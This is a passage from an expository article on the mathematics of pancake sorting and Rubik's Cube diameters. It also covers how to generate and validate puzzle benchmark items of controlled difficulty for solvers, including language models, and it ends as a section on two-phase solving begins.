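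Over all 720 stacks, the distances add up to 3,295 and the breakpoints to 3,000. A stack's distance is never less than its number of breakpoints, so the two can differ for at most 295 stacks. They are therefore equal for at least 425 stacks, or 59 percent.

Cibulka uses the same idea to estimate the average for tall stacks. A shuffled stack has on average fewer than two places without a breakpoint, so sorting it takes at least n − 2 flips on average. For an upper bound, Cibulka gives a randomized method that needs at most 17n/12 + 9 flips on average. Gates and Papadimitriou's older method often did better in experiments, although nobody has proved a comparable bound on its average. The older method averaged 122.9 flips on 100,000 random stacks of 100 pancakes.

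The average number of flips needed to sort a hundred pancakes is between 98 and about 123. Most of the uncertainty about f(n), the most flips a stack of n pancakes can need, concerns stacks that a random shuffle would hardly ever produce.

### Burnt pancakes

Gates and Papadimitriou also introduced a version in which each pancake has a burnt side that must end up face down. Flipping the top pancake alone now changes the stack, unlike in the ordinary problem, and n pancakes have 2ⁿ times as many arrangements. The burnt version also helps with the ordinary problem. Once two pancakes of consecutive sizes touch, a method such as Cibulka's can keep them together and treat them as one burnt pancake, since the pair has a right way up.

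Cohen and Blum showed that two flips are always enough to join two burnt pancakes, except when every pancake is in its right place but upside down. They sort that stack by alternately flipping all n pancakes and the top n − 1. For three pancakes this takes six flips, twice the diameter for ordinary pancakes. They proved that the diameter for burnt pancakes is between 3n/2 and 2n − 2 when n is at least 10, and conjectured that the upside-down stack is always among the hardest. Cibulka found two counterexamples with 15 pancakes, which need 25 flips, while the upside-down stack needs 24.

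Jäger and Oijid have now shown that the upside-down stack needs 3(n + 1)/2 flips whenever n is odd and at least 19. For even n of at least 14, it needs either 3n/2 + 1 or 3n/2 + 2, and in most cases they can't say which. They found their solutions with a computer search restricted to sequences that make all the wastes first. For 29 pancakes, this left about 6.2 billion sequences to try. After 31 hours on 16 processor cores, the program had found 20 that work, and Jäger and Oijid extended one of them to larger stacks with a repeating pattern.

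### Where exact answers run out

A program on Charles University's page computes the distance of every stack of up to 13 pancakes and needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory. According to the page, methods that store the list on disk have reached 15. Within that range, a shortest-solution task can have an exact answer key for every stack.

The diameter is known exactly for 16 to 19 pancakes, but a tester has to solve each stack separately to get its distance. Above 19, even the diameter is uncertain. Bulteau and colleagues proved that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general, but counting breakpoints can still determine the distance for many individual stacks.

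When a solution has more flips than the stack has breakpoints, the difference is the most by which the solution can exceed the minimum. Suppose a solver sorts a stack of 100 pancakes with 98 breakpoints in 101 flips. The tester can't tell whether 101 is the minimum, but the solution is at most three flips too long, and a score that allows for a margin of three is fair to the solver. If the solution has 150 flips, the margin is 52, and the tester needs a shorter solution to compare it with.

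## How far from solved can a Rubik's Cube or a similar puzzle be?

The 3 × 3 × 3 Rubik's Cube has more than 350 times as many arrangements as a stack of 19 pancakes, yet researchers know its diameter exactly. Any position can be solved in at most 20 moves if a half turn of a face counts as one move (the half-turn metric), or 26 if it counts as two (the quarter-turn metric).

### The cube as a permutation group

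The cube has 54 coloured stickers. Turning a face never moves the six centre stickers, so each turn is a permutation of the other 48. These permutations generate the cube's group. A player can turn each face by 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees. The half-turn metric counts all 18 of these turns as single moves, while the quarter-turn metric counts only the 12 quarter turns as single moves.

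To count the positions, it helps to think of pieces instead of stickers. The eight corner pieces can fill their places in 8! orders, and each can sit in three ways. The twelve edge pieces can fill theirs in 12! orders, and each can sit in two ways. Only one in twelve of these combinations is reachable by turning faces. The twists of seven corners fix the twist of the eighth, the flips of eleven edges fix the flip of the twelfth, and the corners and edges must either both be in an even arrangement or both in an odd one. The number of positions is therefore

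8! × 3⁸ × 12! × 2¹² / 12 = 43,252,003,274,489,856,000,

or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

### A lower bound from counting

If a puzzle has more positions than sequences of up to k moves, some position must need more than k moves to solve. The Rubik's Cube has 18 choices for the first move and 15 for each later one, since turning the same face twice in a row is never useful. That gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of up to 16 moves, fewer than the number of positions, so some position needs at least 17.

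This count includes many duplicates, because opposite faces don't affect each other: turning the top and then the bottom gives the same result as turning the bottom and then the top. To remove these duplicates, divide each word into blocks, where a block turns either one face or two opposite faces. The next block must then use one of the other two pairs of opposite faces. There are 2 × 6 = 12 such blocks with one move and 2 × 9 = 18 with two. If N(k) is the number of words of k moves that remain, then

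N(k) = 12 N(k − 1) + 18 N(k − 2),

starting from N(1) = 18 and N(2) = 243. The total up to 17 moves is about 2.0 × 10¹⁹, less than half the number of positions. So more than half of all positions need at least 18 moves.

Cube researchers had this bound by 1980, and nobody improved it until January 1995, when Michael Reid proved that the superflip needs 20 moves. In the superflip, every piece is in its place but all twelve edges are flipped. Reid first showed that some shortest solution must start in one of eight ways, which left a search small enough for the computers of the time.

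### Proving that 20 moves are enough

Morwen Thistlethwaite showed in 1981 that 52 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and by 2008 other researchers had lowered this bound to 22. In July 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge lowered it to 20, the smallest bound possible. *God's Number is 20* (2010), their account of the proof, describes how they reduced the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions to about 56 million computations.

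They began by restricting the moves to ten, allowing any turn of the top or bottom face but only half turns of the other four. These moves never twist a corner or flip an edge, and they keep the four edges of the middle layer in that layer. They generate a subgroup of 19,508,428,800 positions. The full set of positions divides into 2,217,093,120 sets of that size, called cosets. Two positions are in the same coset if their twists and flips match place by place and the middle-layer edges occupy the same four places.

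A program can solve the positions in a coset almost as a single problem. If a sequence of moves solves one position, adding any of the ten moves to the end gives a sequence that solves another position in the coset. The program therefore searches for some solutions, extends them to get the rest, and marks off each position it solves. Storing one bit per position takes about 2.4 gigabytes, which fitted in a desktop computer's memory.

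The superflip had already shown that 20 moves are sometimes necessary, so Rokicki and colleagues needed only a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position, not the shortest one. This made their coset program about 500 times faster, letting it handle a billion positions a second. The rate for solving random positions one at a time to the same standard was 3,900 a second, at which all of the cube's positions would have taken about 350 million years.

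Symmetry reduced the work further. A scrambled cube is just as far from solved when it is held differently or viewed in a mirror, so each position has up to 48 equivalent versions. Rokicki and colleagues chose 55,882,296 cosets that together contain at least one version of every position. Each coset took a desktop computer about 20 seconds, so one computer would have needed about 35 years for all of them. Google spread the work over many machines and finished in a few weeks.

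*A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube* (Merino and Subercaseaux, 2026) reports that nobody seems to have repeated this computation. It gives a weaker bound that is much easier to check, based on the fact that the diameter of a Cayley graph is at most twice the average distance. If two positions are as far apart as possible, their distances to any third position add up to at least the diameter, since a route through the third position can't be shorter than the shortest route. The average distance from each of the two is the same, because the graph looks the same from every point, so twice that average is at least the diameter.

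Merino and Subercaseaux solved 500,000 random positions with a fast program, and none took more than 20 moves. The average was 18.32 moves, from which they conclude with high confidence that every position can be solved in at most 36. The program doesn't always find the shortest solution, so the true average distance is somewhat lower.

### Counting quarter turns

A quarter turn cycles four corners, which is equivalent to three swaps, so it always switches the corner arrangement between even and odd. The corners therefore show whether a position's distance from solved in the quarter-turn metric is even or odd, without a search for a solution. This doesn't work in the half-turn metric, where a half turn also counts as one move.

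Rokicki and Davidson (2014) report in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* that they settled this version with about 29 years of processor time at the Ohio Supercomputer Center. Reid had shown in 1998 that one position needs 26 quarter turns. It combines the superflip with a pattern called fourspot, in which the centres of four faces differ in colour from the rest of the face. This position and its rotations are still the only ones known at distance 26. In the half-turn metric, hundreds of millions of positions are at the maximum distance.

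### Where the positions lie

The table combines the counts from both projects. Figures with a power of ten are estimates, as are the 490 million and the 150,000.

| Distance | Positions, half-turn metric | Positions, quarter-turn metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 243 | 114 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 1,068 |
| 4 | 43,239 | 10,011 |
| 5 | 574,908 | 93,840 |
| 6 | 7,618,438 | 878,880 |
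| 7 | 100,803,036 | 8,221,632 |
| 8 | 1,332,343,288 | 76,843,595 |
| 9 | 17,596,479,795 | 717,789,576 |
| 10 | 232,248,063,316 | 6,701,836,858 |
| 11 | 3,063,288,809,012 | 62,549,615,248 |
| 12 | 40,374,425,656,248 | 583,570,100,997 |
| 13 | 531,653,418,284,628 | 5,442,351,625,028 |
| 14 | 6,989,320,578,825,358 | 50,729,620,202,582 |
| 15 | 91,365,146,187,124,313 | 472,495,678,811,004 |
| 16 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4,393,570,406,220,123 |
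| 17 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 40,648,181,519,827,392 |
| 18 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 368,071,526,203,620,348 |
| 19 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 490 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 21 | none | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 22 | none | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 23 | none | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 24 | none | 150,000 |
| 25 | none | 36 known |
| 26 | none | 3 known |

In the half-turn metric, the number of positions at each distance up to 3 equals the number of words given by the recurrence above. At distance 4 there are 43,239 positions but 43,254 words, because a few words lead to the same position as another word. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by about 13 up to distance 15, and by less after that, as more words lead to positions already reached.

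About 95 percent of all positions are at distance 17 or 18. A test of 1,000 random positions would include, on average, about 950 of these, some 60 at 16 or 19, and only two or three at 15 or less (the estimates are rounded, so they don't add up exactly). Only about one position in 170 million is at distance 10 or less. Testing on random positions shows whether a solver can handle a typical scramble, but not how its performance falls as the distance grows. A score of zero wouldn't show whether the solver could solve positions five moves from solved.

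Random positions also make it easy to guess a distance. In the half-turn metric, a solver that always answers 18 is correct about two-thirds of the time. In the quarter-turn metric, a solver that works out the distance's parity and answers 20 for even or 21 for odd is correct about three-quarters of the time. As with pancakes, asking for the moves instead of the distance prevents this guessing.

In every puzzle whose positions form a Cayley graph, the average distance from solved is more than half the maximum distance (the diameter), so random positions can't be mostly easy compared with the hardest ones.

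### Smaller and larger cubes

The 2 × 2 × 2 cube has only corner pieces. If one corner is held still, so that turning the whole cube in the hand doesn't count as a new position, there are 7! × 3⁶ = 3,674,160 positions. The puzzle website cuberoot.me reports that a laptop can work through all of them in seconds, and that the diameter is 11 in the half-turn metric and 14 in the quarter-turn metric. In the half-turn metric, 1,887,748 positions, just over half, are at distance 9, and only 2,644 are at distance 11. A tester can store the distance of every position and choose items at any distance.

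The exact diameter is unknown for cubes with more layers, even the 4 × 4 × 4. In *CayleyPy Growth*, a computer study of nearly fifty Cayley graphs, Chervov, Fedoriaka and colleagues (2025) describe finding it as a problem that has stood for almost half a century. But the growth rate is known. Erik Demaine and four colleagues proved in 2011 that the diameter of the n × n × n cube is of order n²/log n, meaning that for large n it stays between two fixed multiples of that quantity, according to *Word Length and Diameter in Permutation Groups*.

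Another counting argument gives the lower bound. Apart from those near the edges, the stickers of a large cube fall into about n²/4 families of 24, and stickers move only within their own family. With four stickers of each colour, a family has about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ visibly different arrangements. Each step offers 9n possible moves, because there are 3n layers and three ways to turn each. For k moves to reach every position, (9n)ᵏ must be at least about (3.2 × 10¹⁵) to the power n²/4. Taking logarithms shows that k must be at least of order n²/log n. For a 100 × 100 × 100 cube, some positions need more than 12,000 moves.

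For the upper bound, a player could solve the families one at a time with a fixed number of moves each, which takes about n² moves in total. Demaine and colleagues reduced this by a factor of log n by solving many families together. Each family corresponds to a row and a column of a face. If the families where a rows cross b columns all need the same rearrangement, the player can follow the method for one family, but turn all a rows wherever it turns one row and all b columns wherever it turns one column. This solves a × b families in a number of moves proportional to a + b. Each family has a fixed number of possible arrangements, so if the player takes about log n rows at a time, many of the n columns must have the same pattern in those rows and can share their moves.

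### Any set of moves

Some puzzles have far larger diameters for their size. The puzzle described earlier, with nine rings that all turn together, has only 100 objects but can take 223,092,869 moves to solve. Its moves never mix objects from different rings, though, and most researchers expect much smaller diameters when the moves can produce every arrangement.

The main conjecture on this is usually credited to László Babai, although it first appeared in a paper he wrote with Ákos Seress. It concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, except those in which the order of the moves never matters. The conjecture is that there is a constant c such that every such group G, with any set of generators, has a diameter of at most a fixed multiple of (log |G|)ᶜ, where |G| is the number of elements. The even permutations of five or more objects form a group of this kind.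 Since log(n!) is about n log n, the conjecture implies that the diameter of any puzzle that reaches all arrangements of n objects, or all even ones, is at most some fixed power of n.

The best proven result is much weaker. In 2014 Helfgott and Seress, in *On the diameter of permutation groups*, proved that the diameter of both groups is at most

exp(C (log n)⁴ log log n)

for some constant C, whatever the generators. The previous bound was exponential in √(n log n), so for large n this was an enormous improvement. The new bound grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, though still faster than any fixed power. It gives no useful limit for an actual puzzle. Even if C were 1, the bound for 100 objects would be about e⁶⁸⁷, while the objects have only about e³⁶⁴ arrangements.

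Babai's conjecture was still open in September 2026, according to *Word Length and Diameter in Permutation Groups*, and Helfgott and Seress's bound was still the best known. In *Diameter bounds for arbitrary finite groups and applications*, Eberhard, Maini and colleagues (2026) proved that if the conjecture is true, the diameter is at most a fixed power of n for every transitive group, meaning one whose moves can carry any object to any place. They also proved, without assuming the conjecture, a bound of order n⁵ for transitive groups that are soluble, meaning built up entirely from commutative pieces. No known family of transitive groups has a diameter that grows faster than n².

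Computing the diameter is also hard. *Word Length and Diameter in Permutation Groups* proves that deciding whether it is at most k is PSPACE-complete when k is written in binary. If k is written in unary, the problem is complete for a class of questions of the form "does every position have a solution of at most k moves?", even if the moves generate the whole symmetric group.

### Conjectures from small cases

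Chervov and colleagues computed diameters for small n and looked for patterns. They conjecture that if the moves generate S_n and the player may also undo each move, the diameter is at most n²/2 + 4n. The largest diameter in their table for 15 objects is 148, and the conjectured limit is 172. If the conjecture is right, no such puzzle with 20 objects needs more than 280 moves. But patterns in small cases can fail for larger ones. For example, the diameter for n pancakes is n + 1 when n is six to ten, but not when n is eleven.

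They also conjecture that for many families of moves, once n is large enough, the diameter is given by a few simple formulas that repeat in a cycle as n grows. For example, in 1968 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov raised a question about the moves that shift a row of n objects one place to the left or swap the first two. They propose that the diameter is (3n² − 8n + 9)/4 when n is odd and (3n² − 8n + 12)/4 when n is even. An earlier result showed that the diameter approaches 3n²/4 for large n, so only the smaller terms are in doubt.

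If the player may also shift to the right, an earlier conjecture puts the diameter at n(n − 1)/2. Chervov and colleagues proved an upper bound 3n moves above this, and *A Lower Bound for the Diameter of Cayley Graph* (Antiufeev, 2026) proves that n(n − 1)/2 is a lower bound. The proof uses the row in reverse order, shifted by two places. Shifts never change the order of the objects round the circle, so only swaps can reverse it, and this takes about n²/4 swaps. Two swaps in a row cancel out, so there must be at least one shift between each swap and the next, which brings the total to about n²/2. For 100 objects, the diameter is therefore between 4,950 and 5,250.

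*Cayley graph diameters for fixed cycle types are eventually quasipolynomial* (Smolensky, October 2026) proves the repeating pattern for one large family of puzzles, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. The moves in each of these puzzles are all permutations of one kind. With n objects, allowing every swap of two objects gives a diameter of n − 1, and allowing every rotation of three objects gives n/2 rounded down. When there are enough objects, every arrangement contains either a long cycle or many short cycles of the same length. In both cases, a fixed number of moves, q, can put a fixed number of objects, P, back in their places. Adding P objects therefore raises the diameter by at most q, and a matching lower bound shows that from some size onwards it rises by exactly q. The number of available moves in these puzzles grows with n. The repeating pattern is still a conjecture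 for most puzzles with a small fixed set of moves, such as a swap and a shift.

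## How do you generate an instance of a chosen difficulty?

A tester can get a stack of pancakes four flips from sorted in three ways. The quickest is to make four random flips on a sorted stack. A program can also list every stack at distance 4 and draw one. Or it can scramble a stack and have an optimal solver, a program that always finds a shortest solution, confirm the distance.

### Scrambling for a set number of moves

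A scramble takes very little computation to generate and comes with a solution, since undoing the moves in reverse order sorts the stack. But the scramble length is only an upper limit on the scrambled stack's distance from the sorted one.

A stack of five pancakes has four possible flips, r2 to r5, so there are 256 sequences of four flips. A program that draws each flip independently can produce any of them, including the 28 that return the stack to sorted order. The obvious fix is to never make the same flip twice in a row, which leaves 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 sequences.

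| Distance after four flips | Any flip each time (256 sequences) | No immediate repeats (108 sequences) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 | 122 | 2 |
| 3 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 78 | 78 |

The repaired method works almost perfectly for three flips. There are 36 sequences without immediate repeats, and MathWorld counts 35 stacks at distance 3. The counts differ by one because r2 r3 r2 and r3 r2 r3 both end at 1 3 2 4 5, the same coincidence as in the ring of three pancakes. For four flips there are 108 sequences but only 48 stacks at distance 4, and 30 of the sequences end at stacks that fewer flips can reach. For example, r2 r3 r4 r3 gives 1 2 4 3 5, which r4 r2 r4 reaches in three flips.

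The other 78 sequences reach distance 4, but they are spread unevenly over the stacks there. Four end at 2 1 5 4 3 and only one ends at 5 3 1 2 4. Scrambling therefore produces stacks with several shortest solutions more often than stacks with only one, and the former are probably easier to solve.

On the Rubik's Cube, scramble length is a better guide. Three random turns leave the cube three moves from solved only two-thirds of the time, because some turns cancel or merge. But if the tester draws only from the words that the cube recurrence counts, which leave out such repeats, at least 92 percent of 12-move words reach distance 12. There are about 43.6 trillion of these words, and each of the 40.4 trillion positions at distance 12 is the end of at least one of them. At 15 moves the figure is still at least 88 percent. At 18 moves there are more than five times as many words as positions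 in the whole puzzle, and length no longer determines distance.

Testers also use long scrambles to get a typical position, which takes more random moves than the diameter. In *Rubik's Cube Scrambling Requires at Least 26 Random Moves*, Qu, Rokicki and Yang (2024) used a supercomputer to find the exact distance from solved of 53 million cubes, a million for each scramble length from 1 to 52 and a million random positions. They call a cube mixed when no set of positions is more than 25 percentage points likelier than it would be in a uniform draw. After 25 random moves, the distribution of distances still differed from that of uniformly random positions by about 29 points, so mixing takes at least 26 moves.

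In *How not to scramble a Rubik's cube*, Fernique (2025) reports that the 2 × 2 × 2 cube takes 19 moves to mix, while its diameter is 11. Fernique knows of no proven upper limit on the number of moves needed to mix the full cube. Fernique also shows that the order of some corners remains slightly biased under a natural stopping rule, which is to scramble until turns have separated every pair of pieces along all three axes.

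The gap between diameter and mixing time can be far larger. For the row of n objects with shifts both ways and a swap, the diameter is about n²/2, but Chervov and colleagues cite a proof that mixing takes at least on the order of n³ moves. Forbidding moves that undo the previous move speeds up mixing only by a constant factor.

A realistic spread of distances from the solved state doesn't prove that a cube is well mixed. Qu and colleagues' data imply that three random turns from the superflip give distances much like those of random positions. But those three turns can reach at most 5,832 positions, few enough for a solver to memorise.

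### Drawing from a complete list

Breadth-first search finds every position at a given distance from the solved position, a set called a sphere. The program applies every move to the solved position and keeps the results as layer 1. It then applies every move to layer 1 and keeps only positions it hasn't seen before, which form layer 2, and so on. Each layer is one sphere. With five pancakes, layer 4 contains 48 stacks, and a uniform draw gives each the same chance.

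Covering every arrangement of the puzzle takes the most time and memory. Chervov and colleagues needed about 4 seconds to do this for 10 pancakes on an ordinary processor, 72 seconds for 11 and 82 minutes for 12. For 15 objects, their program took several days and 500 to 1,000 gigabytes of memory with only about three kinds of move. They estimate that fifteen kinds could take months.

A tester who only wants positions close to the solved state can stop the search early, even if the puzzle has an enormous number of positions. Twenty pancakes have at most 19 × 18³ = 110,808 stacks at distance 4, which a program can list in seconds. At nine bytes per position, the cube's positions at distance 7 take up about 0.9 gigabytes, but those at distance 10 take up about two terabytes.

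Another problem is that small layers contain few distinct items. The cube has only 18 positions at distance 1, and only two if we count rotations of the whole cube and mirror images as the same position, with one face off by either a quarter turn or a half turn. The hardest level for six pancakes has only two stacks. A test with 100 items at such a level would have to repeat them many times.

### Scrambling and then solving

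For distances too large for a precomputed list, a program can scramble first and then measure the distance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for *CubeBench*, a Rubik's Cube test for language models, at distances 1 to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. They kept a cube for a target distance d only if their solver found a solution of d moves and established that none of d − 1 moves exists. They report that the solver took seconds on easy cubes and minutes to hours near distance 20.

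The computation needed per accepted item also depends on how often a scramble lands at the target distance. Only about one random cube in 88 billion is at distance 20, so a solver checking ten random cubes a second would take about 280 years on average to find one. A tester therefore has to take such items from known examples like the superflip. Random cubes are also impractical for distances of 12 or below, where short scrambles are a better source.

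Starting from a uniformly random position removes the bias towards positions with several shortest solutions, which checking the distance does not. Speedcubing competitions already do this. The World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations* (2025) require a scramble that produces a random state, with equal probability for every state at least two moves from solved, which excludes only 19 positions. For cubes from 5 × 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 × 7, the rules allow "sufficiently many random moves" instead.

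For any other permutation group, the program can draw a random arrangement using the table of words from the Schreier-Sims method. It picks one entry at random from each row and multiplies them, starting with the last row. Every reachable arrangement comes from exactly one such choice, so all are equally likely.

Two mistakes can survive the solver check. The first is to measure distance in different moves from the ones the player can make. *CubeBench* counts a half turn as one move but lets a model issue only quarter turns, so a cube labelled 1 may need two commands, and one labelled 8 may need anything from 8 to 16. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025), a separate test with a similar name, uses one metric for both scrambling and scoring.

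The second is a wrong label. In one of Gao and colleagues' case studies, OpenAI's GPT-5 solves a cube labelled as distance 8 in four moves. The label must be wrong, either on the cube itself or in the case study, because a four-move solution proves that the distance is at most 4. A tester can catch many such errors with little extra work by comparing the length of every correct solution with the label.

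### When distance should predict difficulty

Distance should matter a great deal for a solver that searches. On the cube, a plain breadth-first search reaches 46,741 positions within four moves, and 1.3 billion at exactly eight moves. Good pruning slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

A solver with a fixed method doesn't search in this way. The beginner's method that Gao and colleagues describe has seven steps, each using memorised sequences. With it, a solver can handle a cube at distance 20 about as easily as one at distance 12. Fernique notes that players use more moves than necessary because they prefer short sequences whose effects are easy to follow. The largest-first method for pancakes likewise uses the same routine for every stack.

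Some positions are easy because of their pattern, like the reversed stack, which a single flip sorts. The cube's checkerboard pattern takes six half turns, one for each face, a solution that is far easier to see than that of an ordinary position at distance 6. The superflip is at the maximum distance, but a solver can recall its published solution. Positions with only a few pieces out of place can also be easy for someone who knows a sequence that moves just those pieces, even if the sequence is fairly long.

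Two items at the same distance can also differ in difficulty. The stacks 2 4 3 1 and 1 3 2 4 are both three flips from sorted. The first has three breakpoints, and the flips r3, r2 and r4 each remove one. The second has only two, so any shortest solution includes a waste, a flip that removes no breakpoint. A solver that only makes flips that remove a breakpoint will sort the first stack but get stuck on the second.

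*ClassicLogic* (2026), a benchmark of classic puzzle games, bases its difficulty levels on this kind of difference. A puzzle fits a level if a solver limited to the strategies up to that level can solve it. For pancake sorting, a tester could control the number of wasted flips as well as the distance.

In a product task, the solver has to follow every move, so the distance of the final stack should hardly matter. The natural way to control difficulty is to change the length of the word, as long as the word has no shortcuts. For instance, r2 r3 repeated 300 times is 600 flips long, but a solver who notices that (r2 r3)³ is the identity can answer at once.

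### The other controls

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Number of objects | Length of the prompt, number of positions and usually the largest distance |
| Set of moves | Choices at each step, range of distances, and whether a simple method finds shortest solutions |
| Word length, in a product task | Number of updates the solver has to track |
| Moves allowed beyond the shortest solution | Whether the solver needs to search at all |
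| Notation | Work needed to read the position and write the answer |
| Full or partial view | Whether the solver has to explore before it can plan |
| Permission to run code | Whether a program can do the tracking and the search |

The set of moves can matter more than the number of objects. Eight objects have 40,320 arrangements, and each set of moves below can reach all of them. Chervov and colleagues collect results that give the diameter, the largest number of moves any arrangement can need. It is 7 if a player may swap any two objects, 10 if every swap must involve the first object, and 28 if only neighbours in a row may swap. It falls from 28 to 16 if the two ends of the row also count as neighbours, and it is 9 for pancake flips. Neighbour swaps in a row have the largest diameter of these but are not the hardest puzzle, because bubble sort always finds a shortest solution, whereas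 finding one with pancake flips is NP-hard.

A move limit can determine which skill a task measures. The largest-first method sorts ten pancakes in at most 17 flips, so a limit of 17 lets a solver pass without search. A limit equal to the stack's distance from sorted order requires a shortest solution. With no limit, random flips can solve a small puzzle, since a program that makes random flips on a stack of five pancakes returns to the sorted stack every 120 flips on average.

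Notation can also have a large effect on difficulty. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models on *NOLLI*, a set of generated puzzles in English and Korean. Translating the instructions hardly mattered for eight puzzle types, where the gap between the languages was at most 5 percentage points in all 12 models that scored above 3 percent overall. But when the symbols changed too, one model scored 74 percent on a cipher in English and 6 percent on a cipher over the letters that make up Korean syllables. The two ciphers differ in more than script, so notation may not explain the whole gap.

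In *CubeBench*, Gao and colleagues gave models a solver that expected the 54 stickers in a different order from the one in the prompt. On cubes close to solved, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 35 percent of the time when it had to reorder the stickers itself and every time when the tool reordered them.

The same benchmark also varies how it shows the cube. A model gets the whole cube as text, the whole cube as an unfolded picture, or a picture of one face or one corner with commands for viewing the rest. Switching from text to pictures doesn't change the distance to the solved state, but the model must also work out the position from the picture.

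A tester who changes several controls at once can't tell which of them caused a drop in scores. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a generator of training problems, has a single setting that adjusts factors such as proof depth, number of variables and plan length. This is convenient for training, but *CogniLoad*'s (2025) design is more useful for diagnosis because its logic puzzles have separate settings for length, intrinsic difficulty and the share of irrelevant statements.

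### Testing whether a control works

Choi and colleagues compared puzzle size with measured difficulty and found that in 7 of their 15 puzzle types, size didn't grow from the easy level to the hard one. In the English cipher, the easy texts were 20 to 24 characters long and the hard ones only 6 to 10, but the hard texts used two layers of encryption, and accuracy on them was 52 points lower. A tester should therefore treat distance, like size, as a guess about difficulty until solvers have tried the items.

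The first requirement is enough items at each level. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) used five instances for each puzzle and level, as *CubeBench* did for each distance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 20 for each setting, and Choi and colleagues used 100. The Wilson interval, which Anand and Shareghi also report, gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed score. At the usual 95 percent level:

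| Items per level | True rate if the solver gets none right | True rate if it gets 60 percent right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 43% | 23 to 88% |
| 20 | 0 to 16% | 39 to 78% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% | 50 to 69% |
| 400 | 0 to 1% | 55 to 65% |

A solver that succeeds 40 percent of the time at distance 8 could plausibly score zero on five items. Running the same five items again, as Gao and colleagues did in one analysis, shows how much a model's answers vary but gives little information about how it would do on other positions at that distance. Even 100 items are too few to reliably detect small drops in accuracy. A tester needs about 325 items at each level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 75 to 65 percent.

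The next step is to work out a random-guess baseline. Anand and Shareghi give four options for each question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and they spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions so that a model can't gain by favouring one letter. When the answer is a sequence of moves, the baseline changes with distance. For five pancakes, a random flip sorts a stack at distance 1 a quarter of the time, while four random flips without immediate repeats sort a stack at distance 4 only 1.5 percent of the time on average. Some of the drop in a solver's score from distance 1 to 4 may therefore come from lucky guesses becoming rarer.

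A tester can check what each level requires by running simple programs on it. For pancakes, these can be the largest-first method and a program that always removes a breakpoint when it can. For cubes a few moves from solved, a short breadth-first search is enough. If one of these programs passes every level, the difficulty setting may still change how much work the solver has to do, but no level requires a cleverer method. Gao and colleagues trained a small neural network on cubes one to four moves from solved, and it matched the best language model in their test, at 75 percent.

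The levels also have to be ones where solvers' scores differ. *SortBench* (2025), which asks models to sort lists, found no significant differences between models on lists of up to 8 items. A gap appeared at 16 items, and almost all the differences were significant only at 256. Levels where every solver scores zero don't distinguish between solvers either.

Choi and colleagues instead adjusted each generator until Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored within 10 percentage points of 75, 50 and 25 percent on the easy, medium and hard levels. They then generated new items for eight tasks with the same settings. The levels kept their order in all eight tasks, and 20 of the 24 scores stayed within their target ranges.

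Such levels depend on the model used to set them, so they need to be checked on other models. Across the 12 models that scored above 3 percent overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 85 percent of model-task pairs. Choi and colleagues also recalibrated four tasks with each of two other reference models and tested each version on the other of the two. The order held in seven of eight cases. The exception was the Korean cipher, where one model scored 11, 18 and 0 percent from easy to hard, which is too close to zero to establish an order.

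## How do search programs and trained networks solve these puzzles?

Programs could solve Rubik's Cubes long before language models existed. Some search with tables that people designed around the cube's group. Others use a neural network, a function with many parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the function fits its examples.

### Searching with a lower bound

Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, reported the first optimal solutions to random cubes, with a median length of 18 moves. Korf's search method, iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), looks for a solution within a limited number of moves and raises the limit each time it fails. It avoids trying every sequence of moves by using a lower bound on the number of moves still needed. If the moves made so far plus this bound exceed the limit, the program drops that branch because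 it can't lead to a solution within the limit.

For pancakes, the number of breakpoints is such a bound. The stack 1 3 2 4 has two, so the search starts with a limit of two flips:

1. With a limit of 2, the flips r2, r3 and r4 lead to stacks with two, two and three breakpoints. Adding the flip already made gives 3, 3 and 4, all over the limit, so no two-flip solution exists.
2. With a limit of 3, the program can continue after r2, which gives 3 1 2 4. The flip r3 then gives 2 1 3 4, with one breakpoint and a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and r2 sorts the stack.

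The failed search ruled out anything shorter, so r2 r3 r2 is the shortest solution. This proof works only if the bound never exceeds the true distance, a property called admissibility. If the bound were too high, the program could drop the branch containing the shortest solution.

For the cube, Korf took the bound from pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for part of the puzzle. The corners alone have 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough for a breadth-first search to list. Solving the whole cube also solves its corners, so it takes at least as many moves as the table gives for them. Other tables hold distances for sets of edges, and the program uses the largest value from any table. The sum of the values would not be a valid lower bound, because one turn moves both corners and edges and could be counted more than once.

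Larger tables give better bounds. Korf hypothesised that running time multiplied by memory equals the number of positions, so doubling the memory would halve the time. *CayleyPy RL* (Chervov and colleagues) reports that the 1997 tables took up 82 megabytes. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Tomas Rokicki's later solver uses 182 gigabytes, along with more knowledge of the cube's group, and averages 2.2 seconds per random cube. The solver averages nearly four hours on the three known positions at distance 26 in the quarter-turn metric.

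### Solving in two phases

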